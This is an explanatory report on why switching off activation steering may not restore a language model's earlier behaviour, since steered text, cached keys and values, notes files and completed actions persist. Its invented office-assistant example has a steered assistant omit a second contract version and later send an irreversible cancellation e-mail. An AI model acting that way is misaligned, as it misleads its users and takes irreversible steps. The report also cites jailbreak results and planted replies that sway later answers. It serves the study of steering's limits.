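# Why switching off activation steering may not restore a language model's earlier behaviour

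## What activation steering is and what a conversation stores

Activation steering changes a large language model's behaviour by adding a vector (a list of numbers) to its internal activations as it processes text, without changing its trained weights. Researchers have used such vectors to change how readily models refuse requests, flatter their users or commit to an answer. Because the weights stay the same, setting the vector's strength to zero restores the original computation, which is a large part of the method's appeal. *TopoSteer* (Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues, 2026) calls fine-tuning and reinforcement learning "irreversible" and presents steering as the lightweight alternative.

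As a model is used, the conversation accumulates text, stored computations, notes and completed actions, some of which may date from when the steering vector was on. Removing the vector, returning the session to a clean state and undoing what happened in the outside world are separate tasks.

### Inside the model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with its own number in the model's vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. A program picks one, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again.

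Between input and output lies a stack of layers, 32 of them in a typical model with 7 billion parameters. For each token position the model carries a vector of a few thousand numbers up through the stack. This running vector is the residual stream. Each layer adds to it twice, as Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, set out:

h̃ᵢ = hᵢ + Attn(h₁, …, hᵢ)

hᵢ (next layer) = h̃ᵢ + MLP(h̃ᵢ)

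Here hᵢ is the residual stream at position i. The MLP is a small feed-forward network that works on one position at a time. Attention is the part that moves information between positions, and it only looks backwards. It turns each position's vector into a query, a key and a value, by multiplying it with three learned matrices. To compute the output at the current position, an attention head compares that position's query q with the key kⱼ of every position up to and including its own, and takes a weighted average of their values uⱼ:

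output = Σ aⱼuⱼ / Σ aⱼ, where aⱼ = exp(q·kⱼ / √d)

and d is the length of the key vectors. A close match between query and key gives a large weight. So a change to the residual stream at one position can reach any later position, by way of the altered key and value.

### The steering update

Steering adds one line to this computation. At a chosen layer and chosen token positions, the program replaces

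h ← h + αv

where v is the steering vector and α, a single number, is the steering strength. The moment from which α is zero is the switch-off.

The usual way to compute v is to take a difference of means. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, generated 500 responses that showed a trait such as joy or malice, and 500 that did not. They ran both sets through the model, averaged each set's activations at one layer, and subtracted the second average from the first. The subtraction is meant to cancel whatever the two sets have in common and leave the trait. This method relies on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that models encode high-level concepts as directions in activation space. Since layers add to the residual stream and do not overwrite it, the term αv carries through to the output, together with whatever the later layers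 compute in response to it.

The sign of α determines whether the model moves towards the trait or away from it, and its size determines how far. Taimeshkhanov and colleagues derived the effect of α for a simplified model and checked the predictions on eleven language models. As α grows, most tokens related to the target concept first gain probability and then lose it again, while a few tokens come to dominate. When α is near zero, the model's general prediction error rises roughly in proportion to α², so even mild steering makes its predictions slightly worse. At extreme strengths, the output no longer depends on the prompt.

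The effect of a given steering strength α depends on how large the activations are. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) points out that the same α can be negligible at one layer and overwhelming at another, and instead sets the strength as a fraction of the activation's length.

Whether steering works can depend on which layers are steered. Nguyen and colleagues steered a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model towards six personality traits. Without steering, the model gave the desired answer an average probability of 64.3%. Steering at three layers picked by one selection rule lowered this to 56.4%, while steering at three layers picked by another rule raised it to 79.7%.

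The operator also has to choose which token positions to steer. Some experiments steer every position of the prompt, some steer only its last token, and many methods steer each new token as the model generates it. Zhu and Zhu tested spans as short as one token. The choice of positions matters a good deal for what remains after steering stops, because a trace can start at any steered position.

### How reliable steering is

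Steering works on average but often fails on individual questions. In *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) built vectors for 36 behaviours in Llama-2-7B-chat, an older open model. The vectors shifted the model away from the intended answer on about a third of the test questions. This share ranged from 3% for the most reliably steered behaviour to 50% for the least.

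Newer models show the same unevenness. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, compared 38 datasets on six models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. The best predictor of steerability was the distance between the two sets of activations relative to the spread within each set, with a correlation of 0.69 to 0.82 depending on the model. This evidence is correlational, but a plausible explanation is that when the contrasting examples do not separate cleanly, their difference is a poor estimate of the behaviour's direction. Steering also has a smaller effect when instructions in the prompt encourage or discourage the behaviour, according to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), a thesis that reviews the earlier experiments.

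Side effects can also stay hidden in ordinary tests. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff*, Goyal and Daumé steered models to stop refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous, using vectors built to preserve refusals of harmful requests. In Llama-8B-Instruct, a difference-of-means vector raised compliance with the harmless requests from 0.84 to 0.92, while the safety score on plainly harmful ones fell only from 0.97 to 0.93. But when the harmful requests were preceded by a jailbreak (text meant to bypass safeguards), the vector lowered the safety score from 0.55 to 0.27.

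All this makes it harder to study what steering leaves behind. If the effect varies so much from prompt to prompt while the vector is on, any effect that remains after it is switched off presumably varies too, and a single conversation is weak evidence for or against a lasting effect.

### Steering, system prompts and fine-tuning

Two older ways of changing a model's behaviour are the system prompt, which places standing instructions before the conversation, and fine-tuning, which trains the model further on chosen examples. A system prompt adds to the model's input, fine-tuning changes its weights, and steering changes its activations, so removing each one means something different.

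| Method | Where it lives | How an operator removes it |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | In the text the model reads | Delete the text from the next request |
| Activation steering | In the running computation, outside the weights | Set α to zero |
| Fine-tuning | In the weights, or in a small add-on called an adapter | Load the earlier weights, or unload the adapter |

Anyone who kept the old weights can undo fine-tuning by loading them again, so "irreversible" is a little strong, but the scale of the operation makes it awkward. A steering vector is tiny by comparison and can change between one token and the next.

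Steering and prompting are more similar than the table suggests. Zhu and Zhu proved that, for a single attention head and under simplifying assumptions, shifting one existing token's activation can produce exactly the same output as adding a prompt token. In practice the two still differ. In *Steer Like the LLM* (2026), Heyman and Vandeputte measured how a prompt changes a model's activations and found that the strength of the change varies widely across tokens and layers, whereas a plain steering vector adds the same amount everywhere. Wu (2025), who works on steering, acknowledges in *On representation steering* that prompting is also the stronger baseline on AxBench, a benchmark that compares such methods.

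The replies that a model wrote while following a system prompt stay in the conversation after the prompt is deleted. Replies written under steering also stay after the steering is switched off.

### What a chat keeps from turn to turn

The model carries nothing over from one turn of a chat to the next. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, its documentation for developers building on the Claude models, describes the usual arrangement. The interface is stateless by default, so the application sends the full conversation history with every request. The application adds each reply to the history as an "assistant" message, adds the user's next message and sends everything again. The model's own words from the second turn are therefore part of its input in the third. Developers may also write earlier assistant messages by hand, so the label alone does not show whether the model wrote them. Anthropic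 is testing an option in which its servers keep the history for a short time and the application sends only what is new, but the model still works from the whole conversation.

Reprocessing the whole history for each new token would waste a lot of computation. The KV cache, named for the keys and values of attention, avoids this. Each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so later tokens cannot change an earlier token's representation. As Hugging Face's *Caching* explains, the server can therefore store each token's keys and values at every layer and reuse them. In an example from the tutorial *KV cache*, the model processes the prompt "Time flies" and the server stores keys and values for both words. If the next word is "fast", the model needs only that word as new input on the following step, because it can compare the query for "fast" with the stored keys for "Time" and "flies".

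Providers can also reuse stored keys and values across requests, for the part of a new prompt that begins with exactly the same tokens as an earlier one. This is safe as long as the same text always produces the same keys and values. Steering breaks that assumption because keys and values computed with the vector on can differ from those computed from identical text with the vector off.

### What an agent adds

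An agent is a language model together with a program, often called a harness, that lets it act. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. The harness sends the prompt to the model, which produces either a final message to the user or a tool call, a request for an action such as running a command or opening a file. After a tool call, the harness carries out the request, appends the call and its result to the prompt, and queries the model again. This repeats until the model produces a final message. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls, and the next turn starts from a history that includes all their results.

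Conversation history cannot grow indefinitely because every model has a context window, a limit on the number of tokens it can handle at once. When a conversation nears a set threshold, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items, a step called compaction. The summary draws on whatever the model wrote earlier, including any text it wrote while steered.

Agents can also keep notes outside the conversation. With Anthropic's *Memory tool*, a model can create, read, update and delete files that persist between sessions. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, starts every session with a fresh context window, but *How Claude remembers your project* lists two things that carry over from one session to the next: instruction files written by people and notes the model writes for itself.

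Tool calls can also change things outside the conversation. Bolin notes that a coding agent's main output is often the code it writes or edits on the user's machine, with the closing message only a report of that work. An agent with access to e-mail can also change things on other people's machines.

### An office assistant, steered for one turn

An imagined session, using a steering vector from a real experiment, can illustrate how these parts fit together. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave Google's Gemma 3 27B multiple-choice questions with an extra option to abstain. They took 25 questions that the model had answered correctly with high confidence and 25 that it had answered correctly with low confidence, and used the difference between the two groups' average activations as v. On 500 other questions, the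 model abstained 66.5% of the time under the strongest steering towards low confidence and 7.0% of the time under the strongest steering towards high confidence. Its accuracy on the questions it did answer was 59.2% in the first condition and 53.7% in the second. For every hundred questions, it therefore gave about 14 wrong and 20 correct answers in the first condition, and about 43 wrong and 50 correct answers in the second.

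"Confidence" here means only readiness to commit to an answer. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) built its vector from a model's ratings of its own answers, which may not be interchangeable with a vector for readiness to commit. In *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026), a vector for committing to a line of reasoning moved the models' stated confidence by less than one point on a scale from 0 to 9.

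Suppose a company runs an office assistant on its own server. The assistant has tools for reading and writing files and sending e-mail, and it loads a notes file at the start of every session. While steering is off, the office manager asks it for the contract with the cleaning firm. The assistant searches the shared folder and finds two versions, neither marked as signed. One sets a notice period of 30 days and the other sets 90.

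The operator switches on a confidence vector for the next turn. The manager asks how much notice the company has to give. The assistant replies that the notice period is 30 days and doesn't mention the second version. It also adds a line to its notes: "Cleaning contract: 30 days' notice."

The operator then sets α to zero, so the model again computes exactly the function it computed before steering. The manager asks the assistant to cancel the contract. Because the notice period seems to have been settled a few lines earlier, the assistant e-mails the cleaning firm to end the contract in 30 days and enters the final date in the company's supplier spreadsheet.

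One run like this cannot prove that the vector caused the assistant to pick the 30-day version, because an unsteered assistant might have picked it too. Only a comparison with unsteered sessions could settle that. The vector is gone, but the confident reply is still in the conversation. The server may still hold the keys and values it computed for that reply, the notes file will load again next week, and the e-mail is in the cleaning firm's inbox.

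## What it means to call steering reversible

Researchers who call steering reversible usually mean that removing the vector restores the original model, which is correct for ordinary steering. But readers can easily take the word to mean that a conversation or an agent will also return to its earlier behaviour. That claim needs an extra assumption, which often fails once a session is under way.

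### What the papers claim

*From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest statement. It treats steering as one of several ways to adapt a trained model to a new purpose, and rates each on eight criteria. One is reversibility, the extent to which someone can undo or adjust an adaptation "without lasting side effects on the model". All three families of steering methods get a plus for reversibility, as do ordinary prompting, adapters, soft prompts (learned vectors that stand in for prompt text) and LoRA, which trains a small addition to the weights. Full fine-tuning gets a minus because it permanently modifies the weights and, according to the paper, undoing it means retraining from the base model.

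They justify the plus given to difference-of-means steering in a single line, saying that the intervention happens at inference and modifies no parameters. They add that researchers rarely evaluate reversibility directly because assessing it is "often trivial".

*When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same conclusion using control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with regulating systems over time. It describes steering as reversible and its effects as temporary, and classes direct edits to the weights as permanent. *ASA* (2026), a paper on agents that call tools, makes a weaker claim, describing steering as "switchable" control without retraining. "Switchable" is arguably the better word, since it implies only that the operator can turn the vector on and off.

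Ostermann and colleagues define reversibility by side effects on the model, and a steering vector leaves none once it is removed. If the definition covers only the model, steering is trivially reversible, but that leaves open what happens to the conversation. They took their ratings from earlier literature and ran no experiment in which a conversation continued after steering was switched off.

### The argument and its missing premise

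The reasoning that leads from unchanged weights to restored behaviour has three steps:

1. Steering leaves the weights unchanged.
2. So setting α to zero restores the original function.
3. So behaviour returns to baseline.

The second step holds for plain additive steering. The steered layer outputs h + αv, which equals h when α is zero. Every later layer then receives what it would have without steering, so for any given input the model assigns the same probabilities as before. This is true regardless of how strong the steering was or how long it lasted.

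In some variants of steering, setting the strength to zero does not restore the original function. In *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026), the intervention first moves each activation to a neutral point on the steering direction, then adds the scaled vector. At strength zero, the model still runs on the moved activation instead of the original one. To get the original function back, the operator has to remove the whole intervention.

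Other methods build the steering into the weights, and then even the first step fails. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) sets out how this works for steering that deletes a direction d from the activations. The operator replaces a weight matrix W with

W′ = W − ddᵀW

and gets the same effect at no running cost. There is then no α to set to zero. The operation also discards whatever part of W lay along d, so nobody can work out W from W′ and d alone, and the operator needs a saved copy. Adding a constant vector, the kind of steering this report is mainly about, cannot be absorbed into the weight matrix in this way.

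The argument fails at its third step. A model's behaviour depends on both its function and its input, so restoring the function restores the behaviour only if the input is also the same. Switching off steering restored the office assistant's function but left the sentence about the 30-day notice period in the conversation. The original model may well treat the matter as settled, just as it would if a person had typed that sentence.

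So the argument is valid only with the added premise that the inputs and the stored state are also as they would have been without steering. This premise holds in a benchmark of separate questions, because each question starts from an empty history. In a session, it can fail as soon as the vector changes an output token. It can even fail within a single answer. Zhu and Zhu steered only a short span at the start, sometimes one token, and still found an effect on the format of final answers that came after the model's reasoning.

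Conversely, *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* reports that a model's behaviour can recover under further training while the edit that embedded the steering stays in the weights. Someone who looked only at the behaviour would conclude that the steering was gone.

### What the next output depends on

It helps to write down everything that the next output depends on:

next output ~ π(· | text, cache, memory, world; α)

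The symbol ~ means "is a random draw from", and π is the probability distribution over what the system does in its next turn, including any tool calls. Text is everything in the model's context window. Cache is the stored keys and values. Memory is whatever the agent has saved outside the conversation, such as a notes file. World is the state of the files, inboxes and databases that the agent's tools can reach. Two unsteered runs from an identical state can produce different replies because each output is drawn at random, so "the same behaviour" has to mean the same probabilities.

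Memory and world reach the model only as text, when the harness loads the notes file or a tool returns a result. The formula lists them separately because deleting the conversation does not delete them. It also lists the cache separately because the text alone no longer determines the cache's contents once an operator has steered some of the tokens.

Each turn adds to the text and the cache that the next turn depends on, and may also change the memory and the world. Steering therefore affects a session directly, through the current value of α, and indirectly, through what earlier turns produced while α was not zero. Setting α to zero ends the direct effect but does not change the text, the cache, the memory or the world.

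Nosrati and colleagues have a simpler formal model that leads to the same conclusion. Its state is the sequence of all tokens so far. At each step, either the operator or the language model adds a token to the end, and no token is ever removed. If an operator steers the language model at step 10, the intervention is over by step 11, but the token from step 10 is part of the state at every later step. The researchers also write that language models "accumulate internal state across turns". Their description of steering as temporary therefore fits the intervention better than its consequences.

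"Text" here has to mean what the model receives, which may differ from what the user sees. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026), a study of persistent agents, recommends counting infrastructure choices as part of the agent's behavioural state, such as when the harness supplies the system prompt and how it restores a session. Two sessions with identical visible transcripts can behave differently if the harness gave the model different hidden text.

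### Three levels of reversibility

Switching off the vector, cleaning up the session and undoing effects on the outside world are different tasks, so it makes sense to name success at each one separately.

Mechanism-level reversibility means that the operator can remove the intervention and the model will again compute its original function. In the notation above, setting α to zero restores the original π for every possible combination of text, cache, memory and world. Additive steering has this property by construction, and α is the only number the operator has to change.

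Session-level reversibility means the operator can return the conversation's text, cache and memory to a state free of steering's influence. For the office assistant, the operator would at least have to delete the confident reply, discard the keys and values computed for it and remove the line from the notes file. Whether the operator can do this depends on the software around the model, a record of which replies the vector affected, and how far the influence has spread. For example, an unsteered reply in turn five that builds on a steered reply in turn two passes the influence on, even though α was zero when the model wrote the later reply.

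World-level reversibility means that someone can undo, outside the model, the effects of actions taken under steering. The final date in the supplier spreadsheet is easy to restore, but the e-mail to the cleaning firm is harder to undo. The office manager can send a second message withdrawing the notice, which is compensation, meaning a later action that offsets an earlier one without undoing it. The firm has still read the first message and may already have promised the hours to another client.

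An unsteered model sent the e-mail, relying on a steered reply. World-level reversibility therefore has to cover actions that follow from steered text as well as actions taken during steering. Otherwise, it would miss the most serious event in the example.

Success at one level doesn't guarantee success at the others. The manager might withdraw the notice in time, but if nobody thinks of the notes file, next week's session would still start from the same unverified notice period.

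### Which baseline

The claim that behaviour "returns to baseline" is also ambiguous, because it could refer to at least three baselines. In the same session, behaviour can return to one of them but not another.

One baseline is the unsteered model run on the present history, with α at zero and the steered replies still in the conversation. The system already does this after a switch-off, so a direct comparison would find steering reversible no matter how much influence remains in the text. The comparison becomes informative if the baseline uses a recomputation, in which the experimenter discards the KV cache and rebuilds it from the text with steering off. Any systematic difference between running with the original cache and with the rebuilt one is then cache residue, the influence of activations computed under steering even where the text is identical. This residue may be small. *VERS*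 (2026), which steered reasoning models at paragraph breaks, measured very little effect on later tokens through the cache.

The never-steered baseline is how the same session would have gone without any steering. Most people who ask whether the effect has gone probably have this baseline in mind. It is the hardest to obtain because that session never took place. An experimenter has to run a second session, and if a real user takes part, the user will respond differently to different replies, so after a few turns the two sessions may be about different things.

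Experimenters can avoid this by fixing the user's messages in advance. The 20-turn test in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* gave steered, unsteered and system-prompted runs the same sequence of follow-up questions, although it tested sustained steering, not a switch-off. *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026), which looks for leftover traces of a persona across a conversation, uses a stricter design. A five-turn script starts from a given first question, and turns two to five must be written before the assistant replies to anything. The follow-ups may not assume that the assistant agreed, disagreed or mentioned any particular point.

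However, a fixed script removes the user's reaction, which can be one way a steered reply affects the rest of the conversation. In the office example, the manager asked for the cancellation after hearing that the notice period was 30 days. If the manager had heard instead that there were two unsigned versions, they might have looked for the signed one. A scripted manager would have asked for the cancellation either way, so the comparison would miss this part of the effect.

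The third candidate is a fresh session, in which the model gets the question with no history. *LLM Persona Unlearning* also includes this test, with a standalone version of the fifth question in its script. A fresh session is a good check at the mechanism level, since leftover changes to the model itself should show up there. But it can give a clean result while the old conversation is still affected. The session is fresh only if it starts without loading a notes file from the steered session.

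| Baseline | What the model reads | What a difference from it reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered model on the present history, after recomputation | The actual conversation, steered replies included | Cache residue |
| Never-steered baseline | The same session with unsteered replies | Everything in the session that steering changed |
| Fresh session | The question alone | The effect of the history, whether steered or not |

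In most steering experiments, the three baselines are the same because there are no earlier turns that could differ. Goyal and Daumé, for instance, tested each query separately and calculated each side effect as the steered model's score minus the unsteered model's score on the same queries. Results from such tests support the claim that an operator can switch steering off between unrelated queries, but they provide little evidence about switching it off halfway through a conversation.

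### An invented example with two states

How can behaviour return to baseline and still leave something behind? A small calculation shows one way. All its numbers are invented.

Suppose that every turn of a session is either "shifted", meaning that it shows the steered behaviour, or normal. With steering off, a turn is shifted with probability 0.60 if the previous turn was shifted and 0.05 if the previous turn was normal. In one run, steering forces turn 0 to be shifted and then stops. In the never-steered run, turn 0 is normal. From turn 1 onwards the same unsteered model produces both runs. If pₙ is the probability that turn n is shifted, then in either run

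pₙ₊₁ = 0.60pₙ + 0.05(1 − pₙ) = 0.05 + 0.55pₙ

The only difference is the starting value, which is 1 in the steered run and 0 in the never-steered run.

| Turn | Steered run | Never-steered run | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.0775 | 0.3025 |
| 3 | 0.259 | 0.093 | 0.166 |
| 4 | 0.192 | 0.101 | 0.092 |
| 5 | 0.156 | 0.106 | 0.050 |

Subtracting one run's equation from the other's cancels the 0.05, so the gap is multiplied by 0.55 each turn. It equals 0.55ⁿ at turn n, which is about 0.0025 by turn 10. Both runs settle at a probability of 0.05/0.45, or about 0.11. The session therefore recovers without any cleanup, if recovery is measured by how often turns are shifted.

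The choice of baseline matters even in this example. If a fresh session has a 0.05 chance of a shifted first turn, an experimenter who used that chance as the baseline would measure a gap of 0.209 at turn 3, although steering causes only 0.166 of it. A gap of about 0.06 would remain in the long run because every conversation in the example drifts, steered or not, and the experimenter might mistake it for a permanent effect of steering.

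Now suppose that each shifted turn carries a 2% chance of an irreversible act, such as sending an e-mail that nobody can recall, and that normal turns carry none. The expected number of extra shifted turns in the steered run is the sum of all the gaps:

1 + 0.55 + 0.55² + … = 1/(1 − 0.55) ≈ 2.22

If each of these turns has a 2% chance of an irreversible act, they lead to about 44 extra irreversible acts per thousand sessions. About 20 of the 44 happen at turn 0, while the vector is on. The other 24 happen after the switch-off, when the model is computing its original function. The gap in accumulated acts rises to about 0.044 per session and stays there, even though the gap in behaviour goes to zero.

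The result depends heavily on the carry-over from one turn to the next. With no carry-over, every turn after the switch-off has a 0.05 chance of being shifted, and there is one extra shifted turn and 0.02 extra acts, all at turn 0. If the chance after a shifted turn is 0.95 instead of 0.60, there are 10 extra shifted turns and 0.20 extra acts.

The steady fade comes from the assumption that only the previous turn matters. A real model processes the whole conversation again at every turn, and a steered statement saved in a notes file can return a week later, so a real effect might fade more slowly or come back after it seemed to be over. It might also end at once if a user spots the mistake. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) did, however, use chains of this kind on real data, to measure how far ordinary, unsteered conversations carry a behaviour forward. The carry-over was strongest for refusals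 and weakest for hallucinations, and it disappeared in inconsistent conversations. Realistic values for the 0.60 and the 0.05 would therefore depend on the behaviour and the conversation.

### Removed prompts and reverted fine-tunes

One objection is that none of this is specific to steering. If an operator deletes a system prompt mid-conversation, the replies it shaped remain. If a company switches from a fine-tuned model back to the old weights, the e-mails the fine-tuned model sent are still in people's inboxes. The system prompt or the weights could replace α in the formula for the next output, and the rest of the argument would be almost unchanged.

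The objection is largely right, and there is evidence for it. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) examined what happens when users try to delete information from chat services. Google's Gemini lets users delete individual prompts, but the information survives in later replies that depended on them. In one example, the user removed the messages that mentioned Paris, but the rest of the conversation still indirectly revealed the information. Ostermann and colleagues are also consistent on this point, rating prompts, adapters and steering as equally reversible.

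Conversation history does not always keep a behaviour going. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* describes an agent whose persona lapsed on the second turn, once the system prompt stopped asserting it. Even 15 turns of conversation in that persona were not enough to sustain it, and the fix was to supply the persona again at every turn. Whether a steered behaviour continues after the vector is removed therefore has to be tested.

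If the same is true of every method, though, "reversible" is a poor way to distinguish steering from the others. Nguyen and colleagues' contrast between "irreversible" fine-tuning and lightweight steering is about how quickly and easily an operator can get the original model back, and steering does very well on that measure. It has no advantage in undoing the text, notes and e-mails the model has already produced. A company that chooses steering over fine-tuning because it is reversible can switch it off faster, but gets no extra protection against what the system did before then.

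Being able to switch steering on and off quickly may even make the problem more common. Ostermann and colleagues consider reversibility especially important in "dynamic or safety-critical settings", where operators may need to turn an adaptation on and off. This produces sessions that mix steered and unsteered turns. Fine-tuning presumably produces fewer such sessions, because few operators would swap a model's weights between messages.

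Steered turns are also hard to identify afterwards. A steering vector adds no text of its own to the transcript, whereas anyone with the full log can see when a system prompt was in force. Ostermann and colleagues acknowledge that switching steering on and off during use complicates attribution and accountability. Unless the operator recorded α for every turn, someone who later wants to remove the steered replies may not be able to find them.

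The objection is wrong about caching. Deleting a system prompt changes the tokens at the start of the conversation, so a server that reuses cached keys and values has to recompute them from that point on. Switching off a steering vector doesn't change any tokens, so the same server will reuse the keys and values computed under steering when it runs the unsteered model, unless someone has configured it to keep the steered and unsteered caches separate.

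## How steered text shapes later turns

Even if the unsteered model reprocesses the conversation after steering is switched off, the conversation still contains the replies written under steering, and these can influence what the model writes next. This influence is called text carry-over.

### Why a model continues what it has written

A language model learns to predict how a text continues, and most texts stay consistent with what came before. When writing a later reply, the model can therefore imitate an earlier one, keep to its position or treat its claims as facts to build on.

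A model can imitate its earlier turns very literally. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) wrote an odd but correct solution to a small programming puzzle, a table listing the answer for every possible input. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never produced that solution in 50 attempts of its own, but it did so in all 50 attempts when the table was in its earlier turns. Under the same conditions, GPT-4.1 produced it once and Gemini 2.5 Pro never did.

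The same researchers asked these models for a yes or no on 56 controversial claims, noted each model's usual answer, and then placed the opposite answer in its earlier turns. The models switched sides in 28% of responses, compared with under 5% without the planted answer. When the user expressed the opposite view instead, the models switched in 18%. The 28% and 18% figures aren't fully comparable, because the planted answer appeared twice and the user's opinion once, but a view in the assistant's own turns clearly influences its later answers.

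A model can also take a value from an earlier reply and never recheck it. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B work through a long list of records and number each one, with its reasoning mode off. At about the hundredth record, Serval raised the number in the model's own line by ten. In all 20 runs, the model was still counting from the wrong number 20 steps later, although every record was in its context. The instructions did ask it to carry the previous number forward, so in a sense it was following them.

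Part of the explanation is copying. Some attention heads find an earlier occurrence of the current words and raise the probability of whatever came next there. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, tested six small models as agents and found that when the harness recorded a failed tool call and its error message, the model became more likely to repeat the call, not less. Among four candidate calls, the probability of the failed one rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after it. Gumaan then replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement and found that the presence of the call's wording accounted for 83% of the effect. An instruction not to repeat the call didn't help. However, the largest model had only 1.7 billion parameters and the copying effect weakened with size, so these figures probably overstate the problem for a modern assistant.

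### What planted text can show about steered text

Nearly all the evidence on text carry-over comes from ordinary conversations or from replies that experimenters planted, not from steering. It is unclear how far this evidence applies to steered text.

Once steering is off (α = 0) and the cache has been rebuilt, a sentence typed in by an experimenter has exactly the same effect on later turns as an identical sentence the model wrote under steering. Experimenters can therefore use planted text to test how steered text can affect the model by remaining in the context.

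Evidence from planted errors doesn't show how strongly a particular steered reply will affect later turns, since that depends on what the reply says. Planted errors tend to be blunt, often a bare wrong answer repeated several times. A steered reply may be a single fluent but slanted paragraph, or it may leave out something important without stating anything false. The figures below are therefore poor estimates of how often a steered session will go wrong.

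Having written the correct reasoning itself did not stop one small model from following a wrong final answer. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) took 147 maths problems that a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model had solved correctly, kept the model's reasoning and attached a wrong final answer. The model followed the wrong answer 69% of the time, compared with 63% when the reasoning was pre-written.

Chebrolu, Jaidka and Yeo (2025), in *From Passive to Persuasive*, did run a direct test with steering. They steered Llama-3.1-8B towards empathy in text-message dialogues and compared four schedules. Human raters scored the replies from 1 to 5:

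| Schedule | Overall score |
|---|---|
| Steered, then steered | 3.44 |
| Steered, then unsteered | 3.37 |
| Unsteered, then steered | 3.16 |
| Unsteered, then unsteered | 3.08 |

The dialogues in which steering stopped scored close to those in which it continued, as would be expected if the steered text influenced later turns. But each schedule had only 10 to 38 rated items, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The ratings were also mixed. Content quality was lower after the switch-off than under continued steering (3.22 against 3.58), which the researchers interpreted as partial reversion. Naturalness was higher after the switch-off than under any other schedule (3.88), which they interpreted as a sign that the first turn's tone carried forward.

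They suggest that the injected direction persists through the model's attention to earlier turns, but their design can't rule out the simpler explanation that the model read a warm message and answered warmly. On an automatic measure from the same experiment, the share of positive replies rose from 0.33 in the baseline to about 0.78 under continued steering. It also rose to about 0.78 in the unsteered dialogues, so most of the gain evidently didn't come from the vector.

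### Wrong answers in the assistant's earlier turns

*Pigeonholing* gives the broadest evidence of how a bad earlier reply can affect later ones. Nam and colleagues tested 10 models on 10 tasks, from geometry and programming to social reasoning. In the condition most relevant here, the conversation contains the same question one or more times, each time with the same wrong answer from the assistant and no objection from the user, before the user asks it again.

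The three proprietary models' performance fell by an average of 38% in maths and 40% in coding, relative to each model's own starting score. These figures combine errors in the assistant's turns with errors that the user suggested. Errors in the assistant's turns alone led to drops of 37% in maths and 36% in coding. The drops varied widely around these averages. The table gives the results for the maths test, which consisted of 43 spatial reasoning problems, and for the controversial claims, with two planted replies in each case.

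| Model | Correct, nothing planted | Correct, wrong answer planted | Switched sides, nothing planted | Switched sides, opposite view planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 45.6% | 16.6% | 1.8% | 20.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84.6% | 79.3% | 4.1% | 39.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.9% | 38.1% | 3.8% | 22.9% |

Sonnet 4.6 lost about 5 percentage points on the spatial problems, while GPT-4.1 lost 29. Yet Sonnet was the easiest of the three models to sway on controversial claims. Stability on questions with a checkable answer may not extend to questions of judgement, so a single score for "robustness to its own history" would be misleading.

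Several planted mistakes lower a model's scores more than one does. Three small open models, with 2 to 4 billion parameters, answered multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks. Their average scores fell by 10% to 42%, depending on the model, after one planted mistake, and by 24% to 62% after five. Each model's drop grew by at least 14 percentage points. The decline also varied widely by task. With five planted mistakes, Qwen3-4B's score fell from 97.0% to 95.2% on school science questions, but from 40.9% to 15.2% on graduate-level ones.

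On the graduate-level questions, which have four options each, seven open models matched the planted mistake in 65% to 94% of their wrong answers after five repetitions. If the planted mistake had no influence, about a third of the wrong answers would match it. The experimenters picked these mistakes at random from the wrong options, so a reply can influence later answers even if the model would have been unlikely to give it on its own. This matters for steering, which can push a model into statements it would otherwise rarely make.

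The answers also became more uniform. The researchers asked each question 50 times and measured how much the answers varied, on a scale from 0 (always the same option) to 2 (all four equally common). For Qwen2.5-7B, the figure fell from 0.58 to 0.02 after five planted mistakes, and fell by a similar amount when the planted answers were correct. Repeatedly getting the same answer within one conversation is therefore weak evidence that it is right.

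The design is fairly harsh, since few users ask the same question six times without comment. But it shows that a model can fail on problems it could otherwise solve.

### Self-conditioning on long tasks

Besides passing on its own content, a wrong reply might make the model more error-prone in general. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) call this self-conditioning in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, and they designed a task to isolate it. The model receives a dictionary that assigns a whole number to each of several common words. Each turn gives the model one word, and it must look up the word's number and add it to a running total. The task requires no planning, and the dictionary stays in the context throughout.

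Accuracy on this task falls as the conversation gets longer. To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors and measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted an answer as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong.

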